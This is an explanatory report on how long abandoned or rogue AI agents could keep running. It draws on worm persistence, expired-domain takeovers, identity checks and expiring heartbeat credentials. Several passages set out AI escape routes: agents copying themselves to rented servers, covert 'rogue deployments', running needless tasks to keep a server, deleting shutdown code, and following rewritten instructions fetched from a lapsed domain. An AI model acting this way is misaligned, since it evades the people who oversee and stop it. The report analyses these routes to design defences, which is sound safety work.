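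The Conficker worm was designed to survive the loss of a control address. Each copy generated 250 new domain names a day and tried to contact them, so the operators needed to register only one. A later version generated 50,000 a day. During 2009, a group of companies and researchers cut the operators off from most of the infected machines by registering or blocking these domains. The worm kept spreading without its operators, and infections peaked around the end of 2010.

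The Conficker worm was on well over six million machines in about April 2010, according to Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker*. Asghari and colleagues put the number at nearly a million in 2014. About a year later, DomainTools reported more than 700,000 infected addresses. Purdue cyberTAP, a university cybersecurity programme, puts the number of infected machines at 500,000 for 2019.

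After the peak, infections fell by 37% a year in the median country, about 23% in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. At 37% a year, six million infections would fall to about a million after four years, which fits the 2014 figure. The 2019 figure implies that the decline then slowed to about 13% a year, although these sources may have counted differently. Leaked keys show a similar slowdown.

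VPNFilter, malware that infected internet routers, declined at a similar rate, a little under 40% a year. According to Trend Micro, the number of infected networks fell from over 14,000 to 5,447 in the roughly two years after defenders took over its control system.

### Patches and new computers

All the patches relevant to the Conficker worm were available by early 2009, almost two years before infections peaked. The worm also cut infected computers off from some of the tools that could have removed it, by switching off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs and blocking access to security websites.

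Replacing old computers probably did more to reduce Conficker. The worm could infect Windows XP and Vista but not Windows 7, so an owner who replaced an infected computer with a Windows 7 machine removed a copy. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of XP and Vista, so owners of infected machines seem to have upgraded later than other people. Replacement might account for the whole decline in those countries, but the study could not separate it from other causes. Across countries, the decline of Conficker was only weakly correlated with the decline of XP and Vista (0.26, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

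Organised clean-ups of Conficker made no visible difference. Countries with national centres that helped owners of infected computers, such as Germany and Japan, did no better than other countries. Internet providers may have ignored the worm because it no longer had operators and seemed harmless. Two North American providers that warned their customers said that some customers repeatedly ignored the warnings and others were soon infected again.

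The same neglect could keep an orphaned agent running on an office computer until someone replaces the machine, and people are likely to be slow to replace a machine they have forgotten.

### When a stranger buys an expired name

Sekoia could take over PlugX because a lapsed address can get a new owner. Whoever buys an expired domain receives the requests of any program that still contacts it, whereas an expired API key is useless to everyone.

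In *Backdooring Your Backdoors*, published in January 2025, the security company watchTowr showed how cheaply a stranger can exploit this. Its researchers collected web shells, which intruders leave on hacked web servers so they can get back in. Some shells secretly reported each new victim to a domain that the shell's developer controlled. The researchers found more than 40 such domains that nobody owned any longer and bought them for about $20 each.

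More than 4,000 hacked systems sent requests to the new owner, including government systems in Bangladesh, China and Nigeria. The researchers only recorded the requests, but wrote that they could in theory have taken control of the systems.

This is better evidence of takeover than of software surviving unattended. Over 3,900 of the systems had the same shell, which sends its report when someone opens its page in a browser. Some intruders were therefore probably still using their shells, even though the shells' developers had abandoned their domains.

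Ordinary software has the same weakness. watchTowr Labs' *8 Million Requests Later*, published in February 2025, describes about 150 Amazon storage addresses that companies, governments and software projects had abandoned. The researchers registered them again for a little over $400, including the cost of recording requests. In two months the addresses received more than eight million requests, some from government and military networks. Many were for software updates or complete programs, and an attacker could have sent back malicious ones. The number of machines involved is unclear because one machine can send thousands of requests.

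In an earlier case, the company paid $20 for a domain once used by a server that held ownership records for .mobi web addresses. More than 135,000 systems were still contacting the domain, according to The Hacker News (2025). Certificate issuers used such records to check who controlled a domain, so the company could have obtained a valid certificate for any .mobi website.

AI agents could be especially easy to take over this way because they can follow instructions written in ordinary language. For example, if Moltbook closed and its domain lapsed, whoever registered the domain next could rewrite the checklist that agents regularly fetch from the site. An orphaned agent might then follow a stranger's instructions while using its original owner's credentials.

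A responsible buyer can use the same method to prevent harm, as Sekoia did. Amazon took over the 150 storage addresses, and watchTowr gave the web-shell domains to the Shadowserver Foundation, a security nonprofit, so they would not expire again. But a provider that never reissued old names would remove the risk without relying on a responsible buyer to get them first.

### What the worms did not need

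PlugX and Conficker needed almost nothing that could lapse. The table compares them with two kinds of AI agent.

| Dependency | PlugX and Conficker | Agent that rents its model | Agent that runs its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | None | Often retired within two years | A downloaded copy that nobody can recall |
| Machine | An ordinary Windows computer | A small server or ordinary computer | Usually a machine with a powerful graphics chip |
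| Credentials | None | At least one, for the model | None for the model |
| Money | None, since the victim pays for electricity | A subscription or a charge for each request | Electricity, or a costly server rental |
| Interfaces | Windows and USB drives or local networks | The model company's, plus any its work requires | Any its work requires |
| Surrounding software | Old versions of Windows, without updates | May become incompatible with the model's interface | Can run unchanged for years |

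PlugX and Conficker did not need their control servers to survive, whereas the npm worm could spread only with working tokens. Losing the servers did make the two older worms less dangerous, because without orders they did little except spread. An AI agent chooses its own next step, so one with a broad goal could continue to act after losing contact with its owner.

An agent that uses a model hosted by a company has little in common with PlugX, because the company can cut off its access. An agent that runs a downloaded model doesn't have that limit. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm in a contained laboratory network. The worm ran on open-weight models hosted on the machines it had taken over, so no model provider could cut off its access to them.

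Computing power remains a serious limit, though. PlugX could run unnoticed on almost any Windows computer because it used little of the machine's capacity. A capable model usually needs a graphics chip with a lot of memory, and the strongest models need many such chips. Far fewer machines are suitable, and because they are expensive, their owners are more likely to notice unexplained use, as would a cloud customer who received a large bill.

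This protection is weaker if the machine is also forgotten, or if the agent works only occasionally. It will also weaken as smaller models improve, because an agent will need less expensive hardware to do the same work. A downloaded model has no expiry date, so it could run for as long as the hardware lasted, unless the chips needed a regularly renewed licence.

The worms also lasted because there were so many copies. At a steady decline of 37% a year, six million infections would take about 34 years to shrink to one. But half of them would be gone in 18 months, so a copy picked at random would have an even chance of lasting that long. The real odds may be lower, because new infections were partly replacing the ones that people removed.

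An orphaned agent usually exists as one copy on one machine and does not try to spread. Conficker's record therefore suggests that such an agent could last for years if it ran its own model, but not that most would last for decades. A rogue agent that copied itself would have the worms' advantage of many copies, but each copy would need either a machine powerful enough to run a model or access to a model running elsewhere.

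## Identity checks by cloud and model companies

An agent that rents a server or a model has at least one account with the supplier, which could stop serving that account unless a person confirms that they are still responsible for it. PlugX and Conficker had no accounts that a company could close.

To limit how long abandoned agents run, frequent identity checks matter more than strict ones. Suppose a freelancer opens a cloud account with a valid passport, sets up an agent on a rented server and later forgets about it. The passport check correctly identified the customer, but it will never stop the agent. If the company asked customers to confirm their identity every year and suspended accounts after 30 days without a reply, an abandoned agent would lose its server one to 13 months after its owner stopped paying attention, or about seven months on average.

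A check at sign-up may stop a rogue agent that has to open its own account. But if an owner opened the account properly and then forgot it, only a repeated check limits how long the agent lasts.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) explains that foreign hackers rent American servers, carry out an attack and quickly move to new ones, which makes them hard to trace. The department mainly wanted records that investigators could request, and was not aiming to end abandoned accounts.

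The rule would have covered companies that rent out computing power on which customers can run software of their choice. It would also have covered free trials and firms that resell other companies' servers. It left out domain registrars. It would probably also have left out companies that only answer requests to their AI models, because customers don't run their own software on those companies' machines. So the rule would have applied to the server an agent runs on, but usually not to the model it calls.

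Cloud companies would have had to find out whether each new customer was a "U.S. person", which included anyone located in the United States. U.S. persons would have needed no further checks. The company would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and the IP addresses they connected from. If the customer was a business, the company would also have had to identify anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it. The company could have verified this information with documents or by other means, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was.

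The proposal also required "periodic continued verification" of the information customers had given. This was the part that could have limited the life of a forgotten agent, but it set no interval, leaving each company to decide according to risk, and it didn't require a person to respond. A company might have complied by automatically confirming that the customer's card still worked and that the email address still accepted messages, and an orphaned agent's account could pass both tests for years. Cloud companies had to certify every year that they had updated their procedures, but that was a check on the companies, not on their customers.

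The Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public whether a company should request identifying information again when a foreign customer returns to an account after more than two years of inactivity. Such a rule might catch an old account that someone else had taken over. It would miss an abandoned agent that works every day, because the agent's own activity would presumably keep the account from counting as inactive.

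### Industry's objections

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked the government to drop the identity requirement or narrow it considerably. In the Chamber's comments, Voci (2024) argued that the checks depend on criminals telling the truth about themselves, but skilled attackers lie or use the account of a real American customer, whom the rule would have exempted. Voci added that attackers move fast, citing the security company CrowdStrike's figure that intruders in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes to get from the first computer they broke into to others on the same network.

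These are good objections to the rule as a defence against hackers, and they apply equally to a rogue agent that uses someone else's account. They matter much less for orphaned agents, whose owners had no reason to lie, so a yearly check could work quite well on those agents even if every professional criminal got around it.

The Chamber preferred a programme of security practices for detecting abuse. The proposal already let companies with such a programme apply for an exemption from the identity checks, and the Chamber wanted exemptions to be easier and more certain to get. This may well be the better approach against hackers. But a programme that looks for harmful behaviour would not detect a forgotten agent that behaves normally, so widespread exemptions would have removed most of whatever effect the rule had on orphaned agents.

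Supporters of identity checks often compare cloud companies to banks, which have to know their customers. Voci rejected the comparison because banks follow standards agreed between governments, while foreign cloud companies generally don't verify identity at all. Banking is also not a clear model for repeated checks. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) describes a US Treasury proposal from November 2026 to make permanent an exemption that spares banks from identifying and verifying a business customer's owners each time the customer opens another account.

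### What happened to the proposal

The Commerce Department appears never to have adopted the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. In January 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer drafted a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), that would give the department 180 days to issue rules on verifying foreign cloud customers. This suggests that the department had not already issued such rules. The bill does not mention repeated checks.

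US policy has since concentrated on Chinese companies that use American chips over the internet. On 12 January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate this access, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In November the department issued its own rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as closing a gap in the existing limits on shipping chips abroad.

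The November rule is much narrower than the 2024 proposal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. An agent that rents its model needs only a small server, and even one that runs its own model would usually need far fewer chips than that. The rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters, regardless of whether anyone there still supervises the agent.

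### What companies already check

Every paid account already has to pass a repeated check, the bill. When a payment fails, a cloud company typically emails the customer, retries the card and, after some days or weeks, suspends the servers. It may later delete them. Bills come due far more often than any identity check that governments have proposed, but they only test whether someone or something can pay. An orphaned agent's owner may be paying automatically, and a rogue agent might earn the money itself.

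Providers cannot shut down a free server for nonpayment, so some reclaim or suspend inactive ones instead. Oracle, for example, has reserved the right to reclaim a free server that stays nearly idle for a week. Other free hosts put a program to sleep when it receives no requests and wake it when the next one arrives.

Such rules save the provider money, but they are a poor way to tell whether an agent has been abandoned. An agent that wakes every ten minutes and then waits for a remote model to reply uses very little of its server's capacity, so the provider might reclaim the server while the owner still relies on it. A forgotten agent stuck in a busy loop could look active enough to keep its server. An agent with information about the rule could also run needless tasks to avoid losing its server.

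Model companies have also introduced identity checks. OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025 and gave verified customers access to its more advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Under the current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may check a customer's business records, a person's identity or both, depending on the product. For an identity check, a person photographs an original government ID and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.

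OpenAI mostly checks IDs before it grants new access, and it gives no date on which an approval lapses. The ID must be valid on the day of the check, but the customer apparently doesn't have to repeat the check when the ID expires. Customers who fail can "continue using OpenAI" with the access they already have. The check therefore doesn't stop an orphaned agent on a verified account, or one on an unverified account that needs no new access.

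If OpenAI retires the model an agent uses and offers the replacement only to verified customers, somebody will have to show an ID as well as change the model's name in the agent's settings. A check before new access can therefore act as a delayed limit on old accounts, but only once, because the account then stays verified.

OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company also "occasionally" asks users for more information, such as a copy of a government ID, and makes no exceptions. If it suspended every account whose owner failed to reply, some orphaned agents would stop. But these checks come at irregular times, and may never reach a given account, so they set no maximum lifespan.

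Key expiry could limit how long an unattended agent runs, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral all leave it optional. A model company could require keys to expire within 90 days, as npm did for its publishing tokens. npm's experience suggests that the company would also have to stop programs from creating new keys by themselves. Even then, creating a key would prove only that someone can still log in to the account, which is a much weaker check than showing a passport. The login check would stop a forgotten agent just as well, though, because nobody would be there to log in.

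### Whether checks would stop a rogue agent

A rogue agent is a harder case, because it may try to pass the check or avoid it. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found no decisive barrier to agents acquiring computing power on a large scale. The analysis was about what future agents might do, since no agent at the time could have done all of it. Even if identity checks don't stop a rogue agent, they could slow it down, make computing power more expensive or leave records that help investigators.

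Egg Syntax's post *Personality Self-Replicators* (March 2026) describes a simpler way for agents to spread. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, describe an OpenClaw agent's character and goals. Everything else it needs is public software or comes from a model company. A large model's weights can take up a terabyte, about 20 million times as much, and companies guard them. An agent can copy itself without the weights by uploading its text files to another server and connecting the copy to the same model.

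In the post's example, a woman tells her agent to make a copy of itself, and it uses her cloud account to rent a second server while she sleeps. An identity check would not prevent this, because the account belongs to a genuine customer in good standing. The same limit applies to any agent that works through another person's account, with or without permission, because the account holder has already passed the checks.

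These small agents depend heavily on other companies, several of which could stop them. Egg Syntax notes that hosting companies can shut down the server, model companies can refuse the requests, and payment companies can block transactions. Each has to notice the agent first. Egg Syntax recommends that hosting companies look for servers that make frequent calls to model companies, but concedes that it may be very hard to tell acceptable agents from unacceptable ones.

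With a repeated check, the hosting company could ask the customer whether the server was still theirs and suspend it if nobody answered, without having to judge whether the server's behaviour was suspicious. A rogue agent with access to the customer's email might answer for them, so the customer would have to confirm in a way the agent could not imitate, such as with a passkey on a phone.

Identity checks by model companies are useful only while agents depend on those companies. In March 2026 Egg Syntax thought that only the most sophisticated models could run an agent for long periods, and expected open models to catch up. They were arguably close already, since the agent that spent three weeks alone in a container that winter used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Most people who use open-weight models still rent them, but from a choice of many hosts. An agent refused by one host could try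 another, and one host with no identity checks may be enough. As open models improve, control will therefore depend less on checks by a handful of leading model companies and more on checks by the companies that rent out powerful chips.

The most direct evidence about rogue agents comes from inside the AI companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored them. METR concluded that the companies' own agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined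 effort to shut it down.

This is reassuring only about agents that somebody is looking for. The report doesn't estimate how long a small deployment would last if nobody noticed it, and customer checks would hardly affect that. An agent inside an AI company would presumably use the company's own chips and models, so it would need no customer account, payment or ID. Expiring internal credentials might stop it if it couldn't renew them.

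METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its conclusion from the spring may no longer hold. Its evidence had some gaps too, because the companies could remove private information from the published report and could have withdrawn without explanation. However, METR considered none of the removed information important to its conclusions.

### What repeated checks would cost

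Identity checks make companies hold more personal data. The 2024 proposal required them to keep a foreign customer's records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. If an agent's activity counts as use, a company would have to keep the records of an owner who forgot about an agent for as long as it ran and at least two years afterward. Voci warned that European regulators already distrusted American cloud companies because US agencies can demand data from them, and that the rule could revive the dispute over this access. Commerce believed that its requirements complied with privacy law, either because the law did not protect the information or because an exemption applied.

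Some honest customers cannot pass these checks. OpenAI accepts passports, driving licences and several other documents, but only from countries it supports, and it refuses photocopies and digital licences. Staff cannot override a result. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a solo developer describes submitting a Taiwanese ID card in Chinese for an account in English. The system reported a mismatch and locked the form, so the developer could not try again with a passport. In another thread, *Organization Verification Policy*, users could not find out whether OpenAI accepted Russian documents.

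Such a customer now loses access to a new model, but a repeated check could cut off a service their business already depends on, perhaps years after they first passed. OpenAI avoids this by leaving existing access in place when someone fails. That is fair to the developer with the Taiwanese card, but it also lets every orphaned agent continue. A company that repeats the check could give long notice and several ways to reply, which would reduce the risk to legitimate customers but let abandoned agents run longer.

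Identity checks may also drive customers away. The Chamber expected foreign customers to choose cloud companies that ask fewer questions, including Chinese ones that it accused of selling below cost. It is unclear how many would leave, and the Chamber gave no estimate. A rogue agent could also move to a company that asks fewer questions. An orphaned agent with a narrow task would probably stay where it was and be suspended, so the option of moving weakens the case for checks against rogue agents more than the case for checks against orphaned ones.

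The work would burden small firms most. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that an employee needs 20 minutes on average to identify and verify one customer and record the result. If a small provider with 3,000 foreign customers repeated the whole process every year, it would spend about 1,000 hours annually, roughly half of one person's job. Quarterly checks would take two people. The department put the total cost of its proposal at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range was wide because it did not know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or more than 1,800. It refused to exempt small firms because attackers could have used them instead, but it let resellers adopt their supplier's procedures. The Chamber wanted lighter requirements for smaller companies.

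A lighter check would avoid most of these drawbacks. To find forgotten agents, a company only needs a customer to log in and confirm that a particular server or key is still in use, not to show a passport again. This takes a minute and involves no new personal data.

Asking about each server, and not just the customer's identity, matters most for business customers. A company that rents 500 servers will pass any identity check, because someone in its finance or legal department will send the documents, and a forgotten agent on one of those servers will keep running. If the cloud company asked about each server separately, someone would have to recognise the agent to keep it, though a busy administrator might well confirm all 500.

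## Credentials that lapse unless someone renews them

A cloud company makes stopping the default when it suspends a server unless the customer confirms that it should keep running. Computer scientists have used this principle since the 1980s, originally to deal with crashed machines rather than forgotten ones. Several recent designs apply it to AI agents, sometimes with time limits of seconds.

### Leases and stay-alive signals

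*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes a way for computers to keep local copies of files from a shared server. A lease gives its holder "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". For example, a workstation with a ten-second lease on a program file can use its copy for those ten seconds without checking with the server, because the server needs the workstation's approval to change the file. If someone installs a new version and the workstation has crashed, the server waits for the lease to expire and then updates the file.

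Short leases reduce this waiting but need more frequent renewal, which added little work. With ten-second leases, the server's load was within 5% of what it would have been if leases never ended.

A computer can also renew its leases before they run out, so it never has to wait. Gray and Cheriton point out that a computer set up this way keeps renewing them even when nobody is using the files. Renewal therefore shows only that the computer is on. A forgotten agent that exchanges its token every hour does much the same thing.

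Roy Sterritt, a computer scientist at Ulster University, proposed a more drastic version called apoptotic computing, in which a program shuts itself down unless it keeps receiving a signal to keep running. The name comes from apoptosis, the process by which cells destroy themselves. Many cells survive only while they keep receiving signals from other cells.

This could work well for an orphaned agent, which has no reason to interfere with its own shutdown. A rogue agent might delete or ignore the shutdown code, so for rogue agents the check is safer in the services they call, where they cannot change it.

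### Heartbeats from a parent agent

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) presents a credential design for agents that split a large task among other agents. In Deochake's example, a coding agent starts 50 sub-agents to repair a company's software, and each gets a token that lasts an hour. The coding agent then starts producing faulty code and the operator shuts it down, but the sub-agents can keep publishing code until their tokens expire.

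Deochake's remedy is to make each sub-agent's access depend on a regular signal, the heartbeat, from the parent agent that created it. With the recommended settings, it works as follows:

1. The parent creates a key for each child, and a credential that ties the child to that parent's heartbeats.
2. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a short message that identifies the current ten-second period, and sends it to its children.
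3. When a child calls a service, the service sends it a random number. The child signs this number together with the latest heartbeat and sends the result back.
4. The service checks both signatures, and checks that the heartbeat came from the right parent and is at most three periods old.

The service can check the credential using only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key. It doesn't have to contact the issuer, so the check still works when part of the network is down.

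If the parent stops, its children run out of fresh heartbeats. The longest they can keep their access is

W ≤ A + H + ε

where A is the maximum age of a heartbeat (30 seconds), H is the interval between heartbeats (10 seconds) and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's. Suppose the last heartbeat covers the ten seconds from 12:00:00. Services accept it for three more periods, until 12:00:40. If the operator stops the parent at 12:00:01, the children lose their access 39 seconds later. A service whose clock ran 30 seconds slow could let them continue for up to 70 seconds.

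Deochake tested the design with agents running GPT-4o-mini. After the parent of five workers stopped, workers with one-hour tokens made another 175 tool calls in 45 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. Workers that needed heartbeats made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then none. In another test, a worker told to ignore authentication errors kept trying, but all ten of its attempts failed. Stopping the top agent in a four-level group of 49 cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds. The checks made the agents' tasks take 0.7% longer.

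Deochake describes the result as a 90-fold improvement, which compares 40 seconds with an hour, but the improvement is 7.5-fold over credentials that last five minutes. Forty seconds is also long enough to do damage, since five workers would make about 160 calls in that time at the rate in the test. The tests ran on a workstation and in a closed test environment, so they don't show whether outside companies would add the check to their services.

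The parent can also cut off a single child by no longer sending it heartbeats. This seems weaker than the rest of the design, because all the children receive the same heartbeat and an excluded child could presumably get it from a sibling.

### Rights that end with their source

A parent's permission may itself have an end date, and its children should not be able to outlast it. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes the rule

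τ(i+1) ≤ τ(i)

where τ(i) is how long agent i may use a right, and agent i+1 is the one it passes the right to. Every τ must be finite, so no agent can receive a permanent right.

The rule limits how long each agent can hold a right, counted from when that agent receives it. On its own, this would let a child's right expire after its parent's. Tallam prevents this with another rule, under which an agent can use a right only while every agent above it in the chain still has that right. In the table's example, a person lets an agent edit a database for eight hours, and the agent passes the right on.

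| Agent | Receives the right | Duration | Own period ends | Right actually ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 09:00 | 8 hours | 17:00 | 17:00 |
| Child | 13:00 | 6 hours | 19:00 | 17:00 |
| Grandchild | 14:00 | 1 hour | 15:00 | 15:00 |

The child's six hours are within the eight-hour limit, but the child loses the right at 17:00 because its parent does. If the grandchild had also received six hours, it would have lost the right at 17:00 too.

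Records that don't expire on their own can remain in other systems long after the internet domain they relied on has lapsed, as *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) shows. A web certificate can also outlast its domain, but its own expiry date usually limits this to 90 days. In the Ethereum Name Service, which connects names to blockchain accounts, the median leftover record is 1.9 years old. In Maven Central, a registry of Java software, the median is 3.5 years, across 4,842 leftover names. These records still exist, so their final lifetimes will be longer. Revoking a leftover certificate removed most of its remaining life, but people rarely did so.

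Tallam's system allows long-running work by having a controller renew the right at intervals, and it records each renewal. The records could help an administrator find a forgotten agent, but the controller can be a program, so renewal doesn't always need human attention.

### What survives a cancelled credential

Once an agent's credential ends, the agent can't use it to start new work, but it may still finish work it has begun. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list several things that can outlive the original credential, including scheduled jobs, other tokens the agent obtained with it, and operations that another service has already accepted.

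To adapt their example, suppose an agent reserves a flight and queues a message that will confirm the booking overnight. The owner cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and checks that its program has stopped. All of this succeeds, but the message is still in the queue, so the airline charges the owner the next morning.

Deleting everything connected to the agent could also disrupt legitimate users, because the program that processes the queue may be doing work for someone else.

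Zhu and Wang propose a six-step shutdown:

1. A central record retires the permission, and from then on nobody can issue new credentials under it.
2. The system identifies the jobs, tokens and operations that currently rely on the permission.
3. Each service begins to refuse actions that rely on it.
4. The system follows every message in transit between services until a service accepts or refuses it, or it expires.
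5. Each service signs a statement of what it has closed and what is still open.
6. A program combines the statements and reports that the permission is finished, still active or undetermined.

If a statement is missing, the result is "undetermined", no matter how long the system has waited. Shared work can continue if it has another valid permission, but the system must explicitly switch the work to that permission.

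The researchers tested 17 cases, and all matched their predictions. In the most informative ones, they scheduled an action and then tried to stop it. The action still went through after an ordinary cancellation, and also after the central record had retired the permission. It failed only when the receiving service had also begun to refuse such actions.

All the tests used local software and harmless stand-ins for real actions. They support the logic of the protocol, but they don't show that real companies could supply the evidence it needs. The protocol also requires a complete list of the services an agent has used and someone to start the shutdown, and a forgotten agent usually has neither. An expiry date could start the shutdown automatically, but it could not produce the list.

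### Copies and restored backups

A spending limit can fail when an agent copies itself. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, also by Zhu and Wang (2026), describes an agent with permission to spend 100 units that makes two copies. If each copy inherits the limit, the two can spend 200 units between them without either exceeding it.

The proposed solution is a central ledger that splits the remaining budget between the copies, for example 60 and 40, and disables the original in the same step. Services check the ledger before each action, so if a descendant was offline when someone revoked its ancestor's permission, its next action still fails.

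Restoring an agent from an old backup could bring back a permission that someone had since revoked, or a budget it had already spent. Under the proposed rules, the restored version counts as a new agent that needs a new permission, and it does not get the spent money back. With this kind of ledger, paying for the model again would not have been enough to revive the agent in the container if its permission had ended in the meantime.

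In two different set-ups, the system made all 32 decisions the researchers had specified. It did so again when they applied it to a code change from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code. But the guarantee covers only actions that pass through the ledger, so a copy with an ordinary API key for another service could keep using that key.

### Who sends the signal

A script could send Deochake's heartbeat indefinitely. The parent is a program that sends a heartbeat every ten seconds whether or not anyone reads its work, so if the owner forgets the parent, the children keep their access too.

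A simple timer, like the one that kept waking the agent in the container, can send the heartbeat, so it might continue after the parent has lost its model. Heartbeats alone therefore do very little to limit orphaned agents, although they make it much easier to stop a group of agents once somebody decides to.

These credentials help less if the parent itself is rogue, because it will keep sending heartbeats until the operator finds and stops it. Deochake recommends keeping the parent's heartbeat key in secure hardware that prevents copying. A rogue parent that moved to another machine would then have to leave the key behind. Anyone who did steal the key could produce valid heartbeats until the operator had told every service to reject it.

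Limiting orphaned agents requires a person somewhere in the approval process. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a system that sends an agent's request for approval to a person's own authenticator, wherever the agent is running. The permission has an end date, and an administrator can cancel it early.

A person couldn't approve a request every ten seconds, but could approve the top agent once a month and leave the heartbeats to software. If the owner disappeared at a random point in the month, the top agent would lose its permission after about 15 days on average, and its descendants would stop within another 40 seconds. npm similarly requires a two-factor check to renew a publishing token. This scheme would still fail if the owner approved every request out of habit.

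### What happens to honest agents when the sender fails

A service cannot distinguish a parent that its operator shut down from one whose server crashed. In both cases the children lose access within about 40 seconds. Deochake concedes that this would be unacceptable for critical work, but argues that refusing access is the right default when a rogue agent could do irreversible harm.

Occasional lost heartbeats are not a serious problem. In a simulation in which 10% of heartbeats went missing, services wrongly refused only 0.15% of requests. A refusal should require four lost heartbeats in a row, which has a 0.01% chance at that loss rate. The paper does not explain why the simulated rate was about 15 times higher.

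Long outages are harder to handle. Deochake suggests giving child agents a supply of heartbeats in advance or allowing a grace period. Both protect honest agents by delaying when they stop. Child agents with an hour's supply would survive an hour's outage, but they could also keep working for up to an hour after the operator deliberately shut down their parent. The operator could shorten this time by telling services to reject the parent's key, but that requires a working connection to each service, which the design was meant to make unnecessary.

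An agent can also have more than one parent. *VERA* (2026) covers this case, for example when a scheduling agent and a billing agent have both authorised the same worker. If an operator cancels one authorisation, the worker should keep whatever the other still allows. This protects legitimate work from a single failure, but to stop the worker completely, an operator has to find and cancel both authorisations. An orphaned worker would keep some access for as long as either parent kept renewing it.

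### Chips that need a licence

These credentials matter only when an agent calls a service that checks them, so they cannot stop an agent from running a downloaded model on its own machine. One way to limit such an agent would be to make its chip require a permission that expires.

In 2024 the researcher James Petrie published a design for AI chips that stop working without an up-to-date licence from a regulator. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, checks the licence. Petrie thought that some existing chips, probably including Nvidia's H100, could support this after a firmware update. The design was meant to enforce export controls and prevent unapproved training of powerful models, so any effect on unsupervised agents would be a side benefit.

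Chip licensing faces serious objections. Petrie acknowledged that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to defeat the check, although doing this to thousands would be difficult. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building "kill switches" into chips would give hackers a weakness to exploit. An attacker who took control of the licensing system could disable chips in many places at once, and so could an ordinary failure at the regulator if it lasted longer than the licences. Foreign customers may also be unwilling to buy chips that another country's government can switch off.

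Longer licences would make an accidental shutdown less likely, but they would also let an unsupervised agent run longer. A data centre would almost certainly renew its licences automatically for thousands of chips at once, including any chip running a forgotten agent.

Licences might therefore stop an agent on stolen chips, or on a machine whose owner had stopped renewing its licence. To stop a forgotten agent in a working data centre, the regulator would have to check what each chip was doing, which would be far more intrusive than checking who owns it. Even then, an agent with a small enough model could run on an ordinary computer that needed no licence.

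## How long an agent would last, and what shortening it would cost

In the documented cases, the length of a term mattered less than what it took to renew it. The table compares the main ones.

| Case | What lapsed | After how long | What renewal took | What stopped | What kept going | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in a container | Model subscription | About three weeks alone | Payment | The agent's work | Its timer, program and files | The owner |
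| Help bot on OpenAI's Assistants API | The whole interface | A year after the announcement | A rebuild | The bot | Its documents and the customer's key | The customer |
| Agents tied to one model | The model | About 18 months from release (median) | A new model name, sometimes other edits | Agents with no substitute | Keys, files and redirected agents | Customers |
| Free Twitter bots | Free access | Two months after the announcement | A monthly fee | Hobby bots and research projects | Probably much of the spam | Bot makers and researchers |
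| npm publishing tokens | The token | 90 days at most | A person's two-factor check | Abandoned workflows that use tokens | Workflows that use trusted publishing | Maintainers |
| Web certificates | The certificate | 200 days at most, 47 from 2029 | Control of the domain | Sites that people renew by hand | Servers that renew automatically | Site owners and visitors |
| PlugX worm | The control address | Within about three years | $7 | The operators' control | Roughly 100,000 infected computers | Victims and police |

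Tokens and certificates both last a few months, but software can renew only the certificates, so an abandoned server keeps its certificate and an abandoned workflow loses its token. Unattended software stopped when a payment was missed, or when continuing required a person's approval or a rewrite. In most rows, legitimate users bore much of the burden.

### A simple estimate

Suppose a right lasts T days and each renewal succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. The agent is sure of its first term, gets a second with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on. Adding these up gives

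expected lifespan = T(1 + p + p² + …) = T / (1 − p)

The table applies this to two terms. Its inputs, like those in the other calculations below, are illustrative because nobody seems to have measured p for AI agents.

| Chance that each renewal succeeds | 90-day term | 7-day term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 days | 7 days |
| 0.9 | 900 days | 70 days |
| 0.99 | 9,000 days | 700 days |

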